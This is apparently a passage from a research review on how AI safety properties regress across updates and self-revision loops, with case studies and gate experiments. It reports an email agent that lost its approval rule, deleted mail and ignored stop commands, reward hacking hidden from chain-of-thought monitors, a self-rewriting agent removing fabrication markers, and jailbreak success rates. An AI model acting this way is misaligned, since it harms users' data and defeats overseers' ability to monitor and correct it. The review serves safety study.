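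Restarting from earlier weights usually stopped traits from building up in the training experiments, but it might not have prevented this failure. OpenAI describes its training as starting from a pre-trained base model, so each update may have reused the previous update's training recipe but not its weights, and a restart does not help if the new recipe contains the fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code

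In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The changes reduced quality, not safety, but the account explains in unusual detail why the tests missed the problem.

| Change | In effect | Intended benefit | Result |
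|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Weaker answers |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed a session after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug cleared reasoning on every later turn |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Worse coding |

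The tests had shown that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the decision after five weeks.

The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see on later turns why it made earlier edits. The new code was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept clearing reasoning for the rest of the session. The agent continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

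The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

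Anthropic later gave the faulty changes to its automated code reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer that raises many false alarms would also have flagged these changes.

A similar bug could weaken a safety rule. The user's words stayed in the conversation, but the model's conclusions about them could disappear. For example, an agent might work out that a folder holds the only copy of some records, and later lack that reason to leave the folder alone.

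The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

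A drop of that size is hard to detect. If an agent solves 80 percent of its tasks, a tester would need nearly 3,000 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points, although using the same tasks for both versions lowers that number. A small loss in a safety property would be just as hard to detect, and harder if violations are already rare.

The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic credits the users who sent in specific, reproducible examples. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and it plans trial periods and gradual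 releases for any change that might reduce quality. More of its staff will also use the public version.

### An approval rule lost in a full inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, in which she says she asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and by her account the summary left out the instruction.

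The trial was the only check in this case, and it could not have revealed the problem because the agent never had to compact its history. The trial tested whether the agent would follow the rule while the rule was still in its context.

A screenshot shows that the agent then ran commands to trash all emails older than a certain date unless they were on a list to keep. Within three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop. The commands continued, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent to end the session. It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted.

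The reference to a keep list suggests that the agent still had details of the task after it had lost the restriction. Summaries of real coding sessions showed the same pattern.

Compaction does not explain why the agent did not obey the messages telling it to stop, since those arrived afterward. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them and carried on. In the experiment modelled on this incident, the agent sometimes deleted emails even after the user had repeated the rule.

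All the evidence for this case comes from Yue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report of her posts, and the explanation that compaction removed the rule is her own. The experiments make that explanation plausible, but only the agent's logs could confirm it. The database entry dates from June and does not mention any later fix to OpenClaw.

### A penalty on written reasoning

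Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if the reasoning mentions what the model is doing. During training, before any release, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) to the written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that were missing from its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start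 of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

Anyone who judged this run by its reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming much rarer. A monitor that caught exactly the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have accepted 11 percent of the bad solutions at first and 36 percent at the end. In the two-state model, this means the verifier's error rate rose during the loop.

If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than 61 percent, so the model probably also used fewer of these terms when it did mention a shortcut. This calculation is approximate because the 26 percent refers to features associated with hacking, not to a count of shortcuts.

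After Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned rewards, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it is only one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

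A property like this can also go unmeasured for a long time. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its own chain of thought better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. If a later model gains or loses such an ability, developers can find out when it changed only by testing older models.

### Thirty-five releases of one coding agent

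Anthropic had to work out afterward which of several changes had caused the damage. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, to separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with the same model throughout. Each release attempted 50 real bug reports twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

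The later releases fixed no more bugs than the earlier ones, to within statistical error, and some early releases did better than their successors. Token use per task nearly doubled. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced specific cases of lower quality to code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Those checks tested whether the software worked, not how well or how efficiently the agent solved tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that developers leave out performance tests because they are expensive to run on every change.

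The pace of development makes this more serious. Qwen Code had about ten releases a week, counting previews. OpenCode, the fastest of the five coding agents in the study, had 18, while Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, had fewer than one. In four of the five projects, the typical proposed change was reviewed in about four hours or less, perhaps partly by AI.

The overall result is more reliable than the differences between releases. With only 100 runs per release, chance alone could move a score by several points. The researchers also labeled each release good, neutral or bad by where it fell in the distribution of all 35, so some would probably have been called bad even if nothing had changed.

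The lack of improvement may also have benign explanations. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which could have held back later releases if they worked for longer and ran out of time. The model stayed the same, but the developers may have been adapting the harness to newer models.

Releases with more new features tended to fix more bugs. This correlation (0.44) would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only one tested, but the study examined 22 aspects of the development process, so one or two misleading correlations are to be expected.

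Lower quality was most often associated with changes to two parts of the harness: the layer that communicates with the model, and context management, which controls what information the model is given. Both Anthropic's bug and Yue's lost instruction involved context management. Changes to security components were less often associated with lower quality, but quality was measured by how well the agent fixed bugs, so a release that weakened the sandbox, which isolates an agent's commands from the rest of the computer, could have scored just as well.

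### Comparing successive models

A developer can also compare whole models across releases. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search started from 400 harmful requests and repeatedly altered them, for example by adding a role-play or encoding the text. It sorted the attacks by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and kept the most successful one of each kind. An attack counted as successful if a small Llama model judged the answer harmful and not a refusal.

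The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first three rows are averages over three runs of the search, and the last row is for the original, unaltered requests.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
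| Unaltered requests | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. But with three runs per model, the test Mitra used gives a p-value of 0.10 even when two models' results do not overlap, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The unaltered requests are arguably better evidence. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to about 45 of the 400 and Gemma 2 to about 21. If the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time.

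All of these figures depend on the judge. When a larger Llama model reviewed 46 answers that the small one had labeled harmful, it agreed on 34. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that was not a refusal, which gave rates two to three times as high but ranked the generations in the same order.

Gemma 4 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded far more often than against Gemma 1 or Gemma 2. Its results on misinformation varied widely between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this probable regression.

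Attacks that the search developed against other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5 to 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A safety test made up of attacks on the previous model could therefore overstate a new model's safety.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used a fixed set of prompts. Professional testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half with images and half without, and the researchers gave them to four models and later to a successor of each. People rated how harmful the answers were. The percentages of successful attacks were:

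| Models | Text only | With images | Overall change stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 4.3 → 26.2 | 6.7 → 27.4 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | under 3 → 20 | under 3 → 19 | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63 → 60 | 72 → 50 | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 32 → 33.5 | 36 → 35.4 | −5% |

The changes stated in the paper don't match the rates. For GPT models, the rates imply a rise of more than 20 percentage points with or without images, but the paper states a small fall for text-only prompts. The Qwen rates are almost flat. Both sets of figures show GPT and Claude getting worse overall, so that conclusion is reasonably safe, but the size of the change is not reliable.

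The newer GPT and Claude models also refused much less often, so some of the rise in attack success may reflect a deliberate decision to answer more of the borderline requests that earlier models were criticised for refusing. Attack success counts any harmful content, so a mildly harmful answer may count as much as a severe one. Seventeen people rated the answers in the first phase and 12 in the second. A stricter second group could have raised the rates, but it would probably have raised Pixtral's too, and Pixtral's fell.

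Neither study can identify what caused a change. From one Gemma generation to the next, the model grew, the training data and methods may have changed, and Gemma 3 became the first to accept images. Mitra suggests that adding images may have disrupted earlier safety training, but notes that a more capable model might simply be better at producing harmful content once an attack gets through. For commercial models, Ford and colleagues could not see the training or any separate filters the companies use. Successive releases may not be revisions in the strict sense, since a developer can train a new model from scratch, in which case a missing safeguard was never added to the new model.

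### Where the cases fit the experiments

The most common problem was a missing test. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, Qwen Code's developers had none for the quality of the agent, and Yue's trial was too small to trigger compaction. Similarly, in the coding experiments, programs lost defences that no scanner rule covered. More tests would not have prevented every failure, because Anthropic and OpenAI each went ahead despite a warning. Anthropic's tests had detected that lower reasoning effort reduced performance, and OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong.

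The GPT-4o update and Google's penalty look like selection, because training rewarded the change that did the damage. Google's case is especially close to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent that removed the markers used to detect its fabrications. In both, optimisation against a sign of bad behaviour removed the sign and left some or all of the behaviour. Yue's lost rule is more like neutral drift, because the work could continue without the rule in the summary and nothing rewarded its removal.

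Deployed systems and successive releases give less support to the theory that small losses add up over many cycles. A single update made GPT-4o sycophantic, whereas traits grew over several rounds in the preference-training experiments. Claude Code's problems also came from a few identifiable changes. This is closer to the document-editing experiment, where sudden drops accounted for most of the damage. The Gemma results don't show a steady decline either, since the most vulnerable generation came between two safer ones.

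Repairs were also far more successful than in the experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic reversed their changes within days or weeks, whereas most of the tests that coding agents broke in long chains never passed again. The companies did better because many users complained and because the developers could go back to an earlier version. Yue's agent had no earlier version of her instruction to return to, and she had to stop it by hand.

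These cases are a biased sample because they became public only after somebody noticed them. Users easily notice flattery, forgetfulness and disappearing emails. A gradual loss is less likely to become public because it has no clear date and no single change to reverse. Silent losses, such as the login function's missing username check, are also less likely to become public.

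## Regression tests and acceptance gates

A regression test checks that a revision has not broken one known behaviour. An acceptance gate determines whether to keep the revision, and can be based on such tests or on a batch of ordinary tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic tested the updates that made their products worse, but those tests mostly checked for other faults.

### What a gate compares

Gates differ mainly in what they measure besides task success:

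| Gate | Keeps the revision if |
|---|---|
| Higher score wins | it solves more tasks than its predecessor |
| Paired significance test | it wins more tasks than it loses, by a margin that chance would rarely produce |
| Harm veto | it scores higher and causes no new harm on tasks that contain a trap |
| Frozen safety text | it scores higher with its predecessor's safety rules put back word for word |
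| Ablation audit | it scores higher and would still be safe after losing any single safeguard |

Suppose two versions of an agent attempt the same 40 tasks. They get the same result on 33, the revision alone solves six, and the predecessor alone solves one. The 33 ties don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other seven tasks would be a coin toss, and the chance of at least six heads in seven tosses is 8/128, or 0.063. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a paired test rejects the revision. If the revision had seven wins and one loss, the chance would be 9/256, or 0.035, and the test would accept it. A plain score comparison accepts both revisions, and it would also accept one that won a single task and lost none.

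The paired test does not account for which task the revision lost. If the one loss in the accepted case was a task that checked whether the agent asks before deleting files, the gate has accepted a revision that violates "delete nothing without approval". Each safety invariant therefore needs its own regression test, and failing that test should be enough to reject a revision, whatever its score.

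### Safeguards that conceal each other's loss

A test for harm can also miss the loss of a safeguard if other safeguards still prevent the harm. In the study that supplied the earlier example of misused credentials, So and colleagues examined this in 411 revision loops under ten gate rules. They used two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards.

In AppWorld, an agent works with simulated apps, and its notes sometimes contain another person's password. One safeguard labels each note with its owner's name. The others tell the agent to compare any password in its notes with the user's own, to check whose account it has logged into, and never to use anyone else's credentials.

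In OpsSim, an agent clears old entries from a simulated computer service. Some tickets come with notes suggesting a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards tell the agent to stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only after a permission error, and do a trial run before deleting by wildcard.

Most loops ran for eight rounds. In 393 loops, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate compared the versions with and without it on a batch of tasks, usually 40, about four of which contained a trap. In the other 18 loops, a model rewrote the harness freely to make it cheaper to run.

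By measuring the harm rate for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards, So and colleagues also calculated the safeguard margin, the fewest safeguards that must be removed before harm exceeds a set limit. They set the limit at 5 percent of runs on trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the AppWorld agent, either the owner labels or the password comparison alone kept harm under the limit. The other two safeguards together did not, with misuse in 5.8 percent of runs. The full set therefore had a margin of two.

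If a loop deletes the owner labels, the password comparison still prevents nearly all misuse. Because harm stays under the limit both before and after the deletion, So and colleagues call it masked. The harness has lost some protection, but the gate can measure almost no effect except on task success.

### Losing safeguards by chance

The agent in AppWorld lost safeguards through neutral drift. Deleting a safeguard had little real effect on how many tasks the agent solved, but the score comparison accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions because random variation between runs often put the new version slightly ahead. It also accepted about 40 percent of edits that changed nothing.

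Five of the six AppWorld loops under the score comparison ended above the harm limit, and four of those had no safeguards left. The final versions solved 36 percent of a fresh set of ordinary tasks, compared with 40 percent for the original harness, so the deletions had not produced any lasting improvement. The paired test accepted only 4 percent of deletions, and none of its six loops went above the limit.

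An approximate formula explains the difference. Let *g* be the revision's true average gain per task, *n* the number of tasks in the batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task. The strength of the evidence is then:

*z* = *g*√*n* / σ

The score comparison accepts the revision with probability Φ(*z*) and the paired test with probability Φ(*z* − 1.64), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These probabilities are 50 and 5 percent when there is no real gain (*z* = 0), and 99.9 and 91 percent when *z* is 3. In AppWorld, ties and the exact form of the test lowered the probabilities for no real gain to about 40 and 1 percent.

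A paired test also rejects many good revisions. So and colleagues estimated that it would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points only 8 percent of the time, while the score comparison would accept it 96 percent of the time. The paired test's rare mistakes also add up, as the theory of fixed gates predicts. In their projection for AppWorld, the chance that a loop under the paired test exceeds the harm limit rises from 0.3 percent after eight rounds to 19 percent after 64 and 77 percent after 200.

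### Losing safeguards that cost something

A significance test offers much less protection when deleting a safeguard really raises the score. In OpsSim, So and colleagues created this situation by allowing the agent only three steps per ticket, too few to run most of the checks and finish the work. DeepSeek solved 30 percent of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100 percent with none.

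Seven of 12 loops under the paired test then exceeded the harm limit, compared with 11 of 12 under the score comparison. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent, all six loops exceeded it under either gate. Selection rather than drift caused these losses. The gains that the paired test detected were real, so it made no statistical error in these cases.

To vary more precisely how many tickets the agent lost by obeying the instruction to ask, So and colleagues allowed four steps, enough for all the checks, and made the owner fail to reply on some tickets. The agent could finish those tickets only by ignoring the instruction. When obeying it meant losing up to 3 percent of ordinary tickets, none of the loops under the paired test exceeded the harm limit. At 8 percent one of six did, at 15 percent all six did, and at 32 percent four did.

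Larger batches made the problem worse. When the instruction caused 15 percent of tasks to fail, all six loops exceeded the limit with 40-task batches, but none did with 20-task batches. A revision with no losses needs at least five wins to pass the paired test, because if wins and losses were equally likely, the chance of five wins in five would be 1/32. Removing the instruction makes the failed tasks succeed, and a 20-task batch contains five or more of them only 17 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a 40-task batch.

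The results of the 20-task loops were somewhat lucky, because the researchers' simulator had predicted about two losses in six. With 120-task batches, five of six loops exceeded the limit at a cost of only 3 percent. But those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60 ordinary and 60 trap tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in these and similar loops. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the exact point at which protection fails is not.

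A larger batch measures task success more accurately, but if nothing else protects a safeguard, it also makes the gate better at detecting safeguards that reduce task success. A larger test may therefore be less safe, although developers would normally expect the opposite.

### What a harm test misses

A harm veto is a direct check for damage, but a batch with four trap tasks is a weak test. If the revised version causes harm in at most 5 percent of runs, four tasks will reveal harm at most 19 percent of the time. In AppWorld, the veto detected new harm after 14 of 18 deletions that put the agent above the limit, but after only two of 29 masked deletions.

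So and colleagues also tried a much larger audit, with 120 trap runs per new version. None of the six loops that used it exceeded the limit, but five ended with a margin of one. The table compares the gates in AppWorld, with six loops per gate. The weaker model is Qwen3-30B, which the researchers substituted for DeepSeek after the loops had finished.

| Gate | Loops above the harm limit | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved by DeepSeek |
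|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, no loop | none | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| Higher score wins | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Harm veto on the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Harm audit with 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Ablation audit | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The paired test did best here because deleting a safeguard in AppWorld gained almost nothing. It would do much worse on the three-step version of OpsSim.

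The lost margin matters when the model changes because different models rely on different safeguards. Either the owner labels or the password comparison was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the labels. It misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs when the final versions lacked labels, compared with two of 200 when they had the labels and at least one other safeguard.

Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 percent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the versions from the looser gates caused about 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the paired test, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that lost margin can lead to harm after a change of model, but it doesn't show that an ordinary upgrade would have this effect.

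### Freezing safety text and removing safeguards on purpose

One remedy is to put the safety rules where the loop can't change them. In four AppWorld loops, So and colleagues tested this while a model freely rewrote the rest of the harness. The final versions solved 73 percent of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate tested with free rewriting, and misused credentials in 1.9 percent of runs with the weaker model. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six loops under the limit, but lowered task success by 5 percentage points compared with the loops that used the score comparison.

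Someone must identify which text matters for safety before freezing it, and text left unfrozen can still weaken the frozen rules. For example, one of the four AppWorld loops added a tip that discouraged extra account checks. Frozen rules also can't improve, so a person has to correct any mistakes in them.

The other remedy is the ablation audit, which tests each new version with each safeguard removed in turn. If a version has only the owner labels and the password comparison, for example, the audit tests it with the labels alone and then with the comparison alone. The version passes only if harm stays under the limit both times. Software engineers use a similar method called mutation testing, in which they break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail.

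The audit kept all six AppWorld loops under the limit without a clear loss of task success. It also kept every loop under the limit in the three-step version of OpsSim, but only by retaining three of the four safeguards, which lowered task success by 35 percentage points relative to the score comparison. The audit requires 30 trap runs for every safeguard it removes, or 1,228 runs across the six AppWorld loops. Even 30 runs give noisy results, since a version that causes harm in 10 percent of runs has an 18 percent chance of passing a test with a 5 percent limit.

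The ablation audit did not prevent the instruction to compare passwords from becoming weaker in any of the three loops where a model rewrote the text freely. In a broader look at free rewriting, So and colleagues found that models seldom deleted a rule outright but often added conditions to it. One rewrite told the agent to check whose account it was in only if it was already unsure who owned the password. When this rule was the only safeguard, the agent misused credentials in 63 percent of runs with the rewritten version, compared with 38 percent with the original.

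Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) address this kind of change in *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant*. An agent that edits its own harness may keep a safety check but change what the check does. According to So and colleagues, the paper's remedy is a semantic floor, which tests whether the edited check still behaves like a reference version. This should catch a rule that has become ineffective, but a masked deletion can still pass because it hardly changes behaviour under the current model. So and colleagues projected a version of this gate that requires each revision to stay under the harm limit. The projected revisions never exceeded the limit, but the margin fell to one within 64 rounds.

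Conversely, every safety rule can stay intact but become less effective. When So and colleagues ran an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, three times on the AppWorld harness, all three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had turned the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. DeepSeek still followed the rules, but the weaker model misused credentials in seven of 80 runs with these two versions and in none of 80 with the original harness.

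The study covers only one kind of harm and four safeguards in each environment. So and colleagues planted nearly all the deletions, so the results show how gates respond to a proposed deletion but not how often real optimisers propose one. They also wrote down 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Only seven of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. Of the other seven, three missed although the results went in the expected direction, and for two the effect was stronger than expected.

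Some safeguards may also matter less than these experiments suggest, because a model may behave safely without them. So and colleagues deleted the rule that an agent in a simulated shop must get confirmation before changing a customer's records. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek, still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes.

### When a loop tests itself many times

A revision loop applies its acceptance gate so often that some useless revisions will pass by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and reports those that reach significance.

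PACE replaces the fixed paired test with a sequence of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the revision at every task where the two versions differ. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the revision if the wealth reaches 20. If the revision is no better than its predecessor, the bets are fair or worse, and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

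The gate can therefore check the evidence after every task and stop as soon as it is strong enough, which would invalidate an ordinary test. This flexibility makes the gate stricter than the paired test. Eight straight wins raise the wealth to 25.6, enough for acceptance, but the seven wins and one loss that passed the paired test raise it to only 8.5, too low to pass.

ZayxShawn tried the gate on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which solved school mathematics problems while another model revised their instructions. When no large improvement was available, the score comparison accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run. In a separate test, 72 to 100 percent of these showed no benefit, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. PACE accepted fewer than one revision per run.

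In other runs, the original instructions contained one harmful line that the loop could remove for a large gain. PACE and the fixed paired test both accepted only this improvement. PACE used about 18 percent fewer test problems than the score comparison.

The 5 percent limit applies to each revision separately. If a loop proposes 200 useless revisions, PACE could still accept up to ten of them on average. A similar betting test had mixed results in simulations by So and colleagues. After 200 rounds in AppWorld, the chance of exceeding the harm limit was 79 percent with the paired test and 12 percent with the betting test. In the three-step version of OpsSim, where deleting safeguards brought real gains, the betting test lowered the chance only from 84 to 80 percent.

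A higher average score can hide regressions, as when an edit fixes eight tasks but breaks six. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts each loss as λ wins, where λ is at least 1. It tests whether the revision's share of wins, among the tasks where the versions differ, is reliably above λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary paired test. With λ = 2, the share of wins must be reliably above two-thirds, so the gate rejects an edit with seven wins and one loss (*p* = 0.20) but accepts one with eight wins and no losses (*p* = 0.039). SAGE also caps the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

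Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on agents that revise a file of working instructions, using four models and five benchmarks, for 20 settings in total. In 19 of them, accepted edits broke a smaller share of previously solved tasks with SAGE than when edits were accepted by comparing scores. On the two benchmarks where the problem was worst, SAGE cut that share from 27–46 percent to zero. Final scores were higher with SAGE in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average.

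Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they measured the reductions in broken tasks on the same tasks that the gate uses. If they did, the gate's design would account for part of the reductions. They also give no margins of error. On four of the benchmarks, DeepSeek's scores with and without SAGE are all consistent with a test set of 82 questions. If that was the size, DeepSeek answered 12, 10, 3 and 2 more questions correctly with SAGE, so some of the individual results are weak evidence. The consistency across all 20 settings is more convincing.

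### Why the winning score is too high

When a loop scores several revisions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose four revisions would each solve half of all possible tasks, and the loop scores each one on 16 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will be about 13 points too high on average. With 256 tasks per revision, it will be about 3 points too high.

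Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models revise their own instructions over 20 rounds. The models wrote four new versions in each round, and the loop reused the same set of test items throughout. When the loop used 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. When it used 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

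Reported gains could occur without any real improvement. In one experiment, a newer model with 4 billion parameters started from instructions that were already good. When its loops used 16 items, the average reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on separate items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A safety score would have the same bias if a loop used it to choose among revisions.

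In a comparison they planned in advance, Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter acceptance rules reliably beat a plain score comparison over whole runs. On a question-classification task, one of the stricter rules, the paired test, ended 7 points behind the plain comparison with a smaller model and 12 points behind with a larger one, because it rejected too many real improvements. The harm that ZayxShawn saw from accepting useless revisions appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in the planned ones.

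One possible reason is that a version that scored well by luck is harder to replace. If the current version's score is 13 points too high, a new version must beat that inflated score on the same items, so even a simple score comparison accepts fewer new versions. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they did not isolate it as a cause.

These results are less favourable to strict gates than those of Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different loops, and Wang and colleagues adjusted their gate's settings on held-out data before comparing it with the simpler rule. Hu and Tang measured only task accuracy, and a gate that gives up 7 points of accuracy might still be worth using if it prevents the loss of an important safeguard.

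Hu and Tang recommend scoring the original and current versions on a separate set of items that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 items, this removed the average bias from the reported gain and used about a tenth of the resources of a 16-item loop. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so 64 items would be too few to detect a small loss of safety.

Hiding the test questions from the model can also limit overfitting. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes programs that change its own weights, and the system keeps a change only if it improves performance on hidden problems. The model receives the number and IDs of the problems each earlier change fixed or broke, but never the questions or answers. It therefore can't tailor a change to a particular question, although the results of many attempts still provide some information about the hidden set.

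### Standing invariants at every release

Two developers have described systems that repeat a fixed set of checks as the software grows. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, by Deepak Soni, describes Antahkarana, a program that runs AI agents and controls their actions. The program's main invariant is that no action takes effect without a single-use token, which a control layer issues only after approving that action. This resembles the rule "delete nothing without approval", except that software usually gives the approval.

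Soni writes the tests for each new feature before the feature itself and runs the whole suite on every change. To check the main invariant, Soni built a simplified model of the control layer and had a program examine all 291 reachable states. No state allowed an action without a token. To rule out a checker that reports "safe" for every model, the program also had to find the fault in three deliberately broken models, and it did so in four to eight steps.

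Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, and Soni reports that all six original action-safety invariants held without modification. Soni's exhaustive check covers three of the six and applies to the simplified model. Rechecking an unchanged model always gives the same result, so evidence about a new release has to come from tests of the actual program. Soni replays records of the program's actions through the model and stops the release if the model does not allow those actions, but the million records in the reported test were synthetic.

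Antahkarana also has an unusual gate for changes to its own policy. It may adopt a stricter rule automatically if the rule passes its tests, but a person must approve any looser one. It also can't edit the code that judges its proposals, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which removed the markers used to check it. Requiring approval for looser rules would have stopped the masked deletions in AppWorld, since removing a safeguard loosens the policy regardless of the score. But this requirement works because the policy consists of thresholds and blocked categories, which a program can easily compare. Checking automatically whether a rewritten paragraph of instructions is looser than the original is much harder.

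*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents use a product as a customer would, report what breaks, fix it and merge the changes. Over more than 285 rounds on two commercial products, the agents merged at least 1,094 sets of changes with "zero regressions". Roy defines this as no regressions detected by the system's own tests in the merged code. The definition explicitly excludes faults that the tests cannot detect, so the products could still have had new faults.

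The tests had known gaps. The quick version, intended for every round, takes 30 to 40 minutes and tries one scenario on each platform, while the full version runs weekly. One of the products generates market signals, and Roy regularly inserted bad ones to test its quality checks. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of the signals that were true but out of date or otherwise of little value. After Roy added fixed rules for the patterns the checks had been missing, they caught all of these signals.

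In another case, an agent built a service for testing trading strategies. All 38 of its unit tests passed, but every job sent to the service failed immediately. The agent had never started the service and tried it. Roy now requires the agent that writes a feature to also write step-by-step instructions for testing it as a user would. A different agent, running a weaker model with no knowledge of the code, then follows them. Roy uses a weaker model because a stronger one might work out what unclear instructions meant and hide a problem that a real user would encounter.

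Some of Roy's other protections only warn the operator. The loop pauses by default after three consecutive test failures, but a steady decline in quality or a missed bad signal only triggers an alert.

Both authors graded their own systems. Soni calls this the fundamental limitation of any safety claim and plans a public challenge in which outsiders would attack the system and software would judge the results. The challenge was not complete when the paper appeared.

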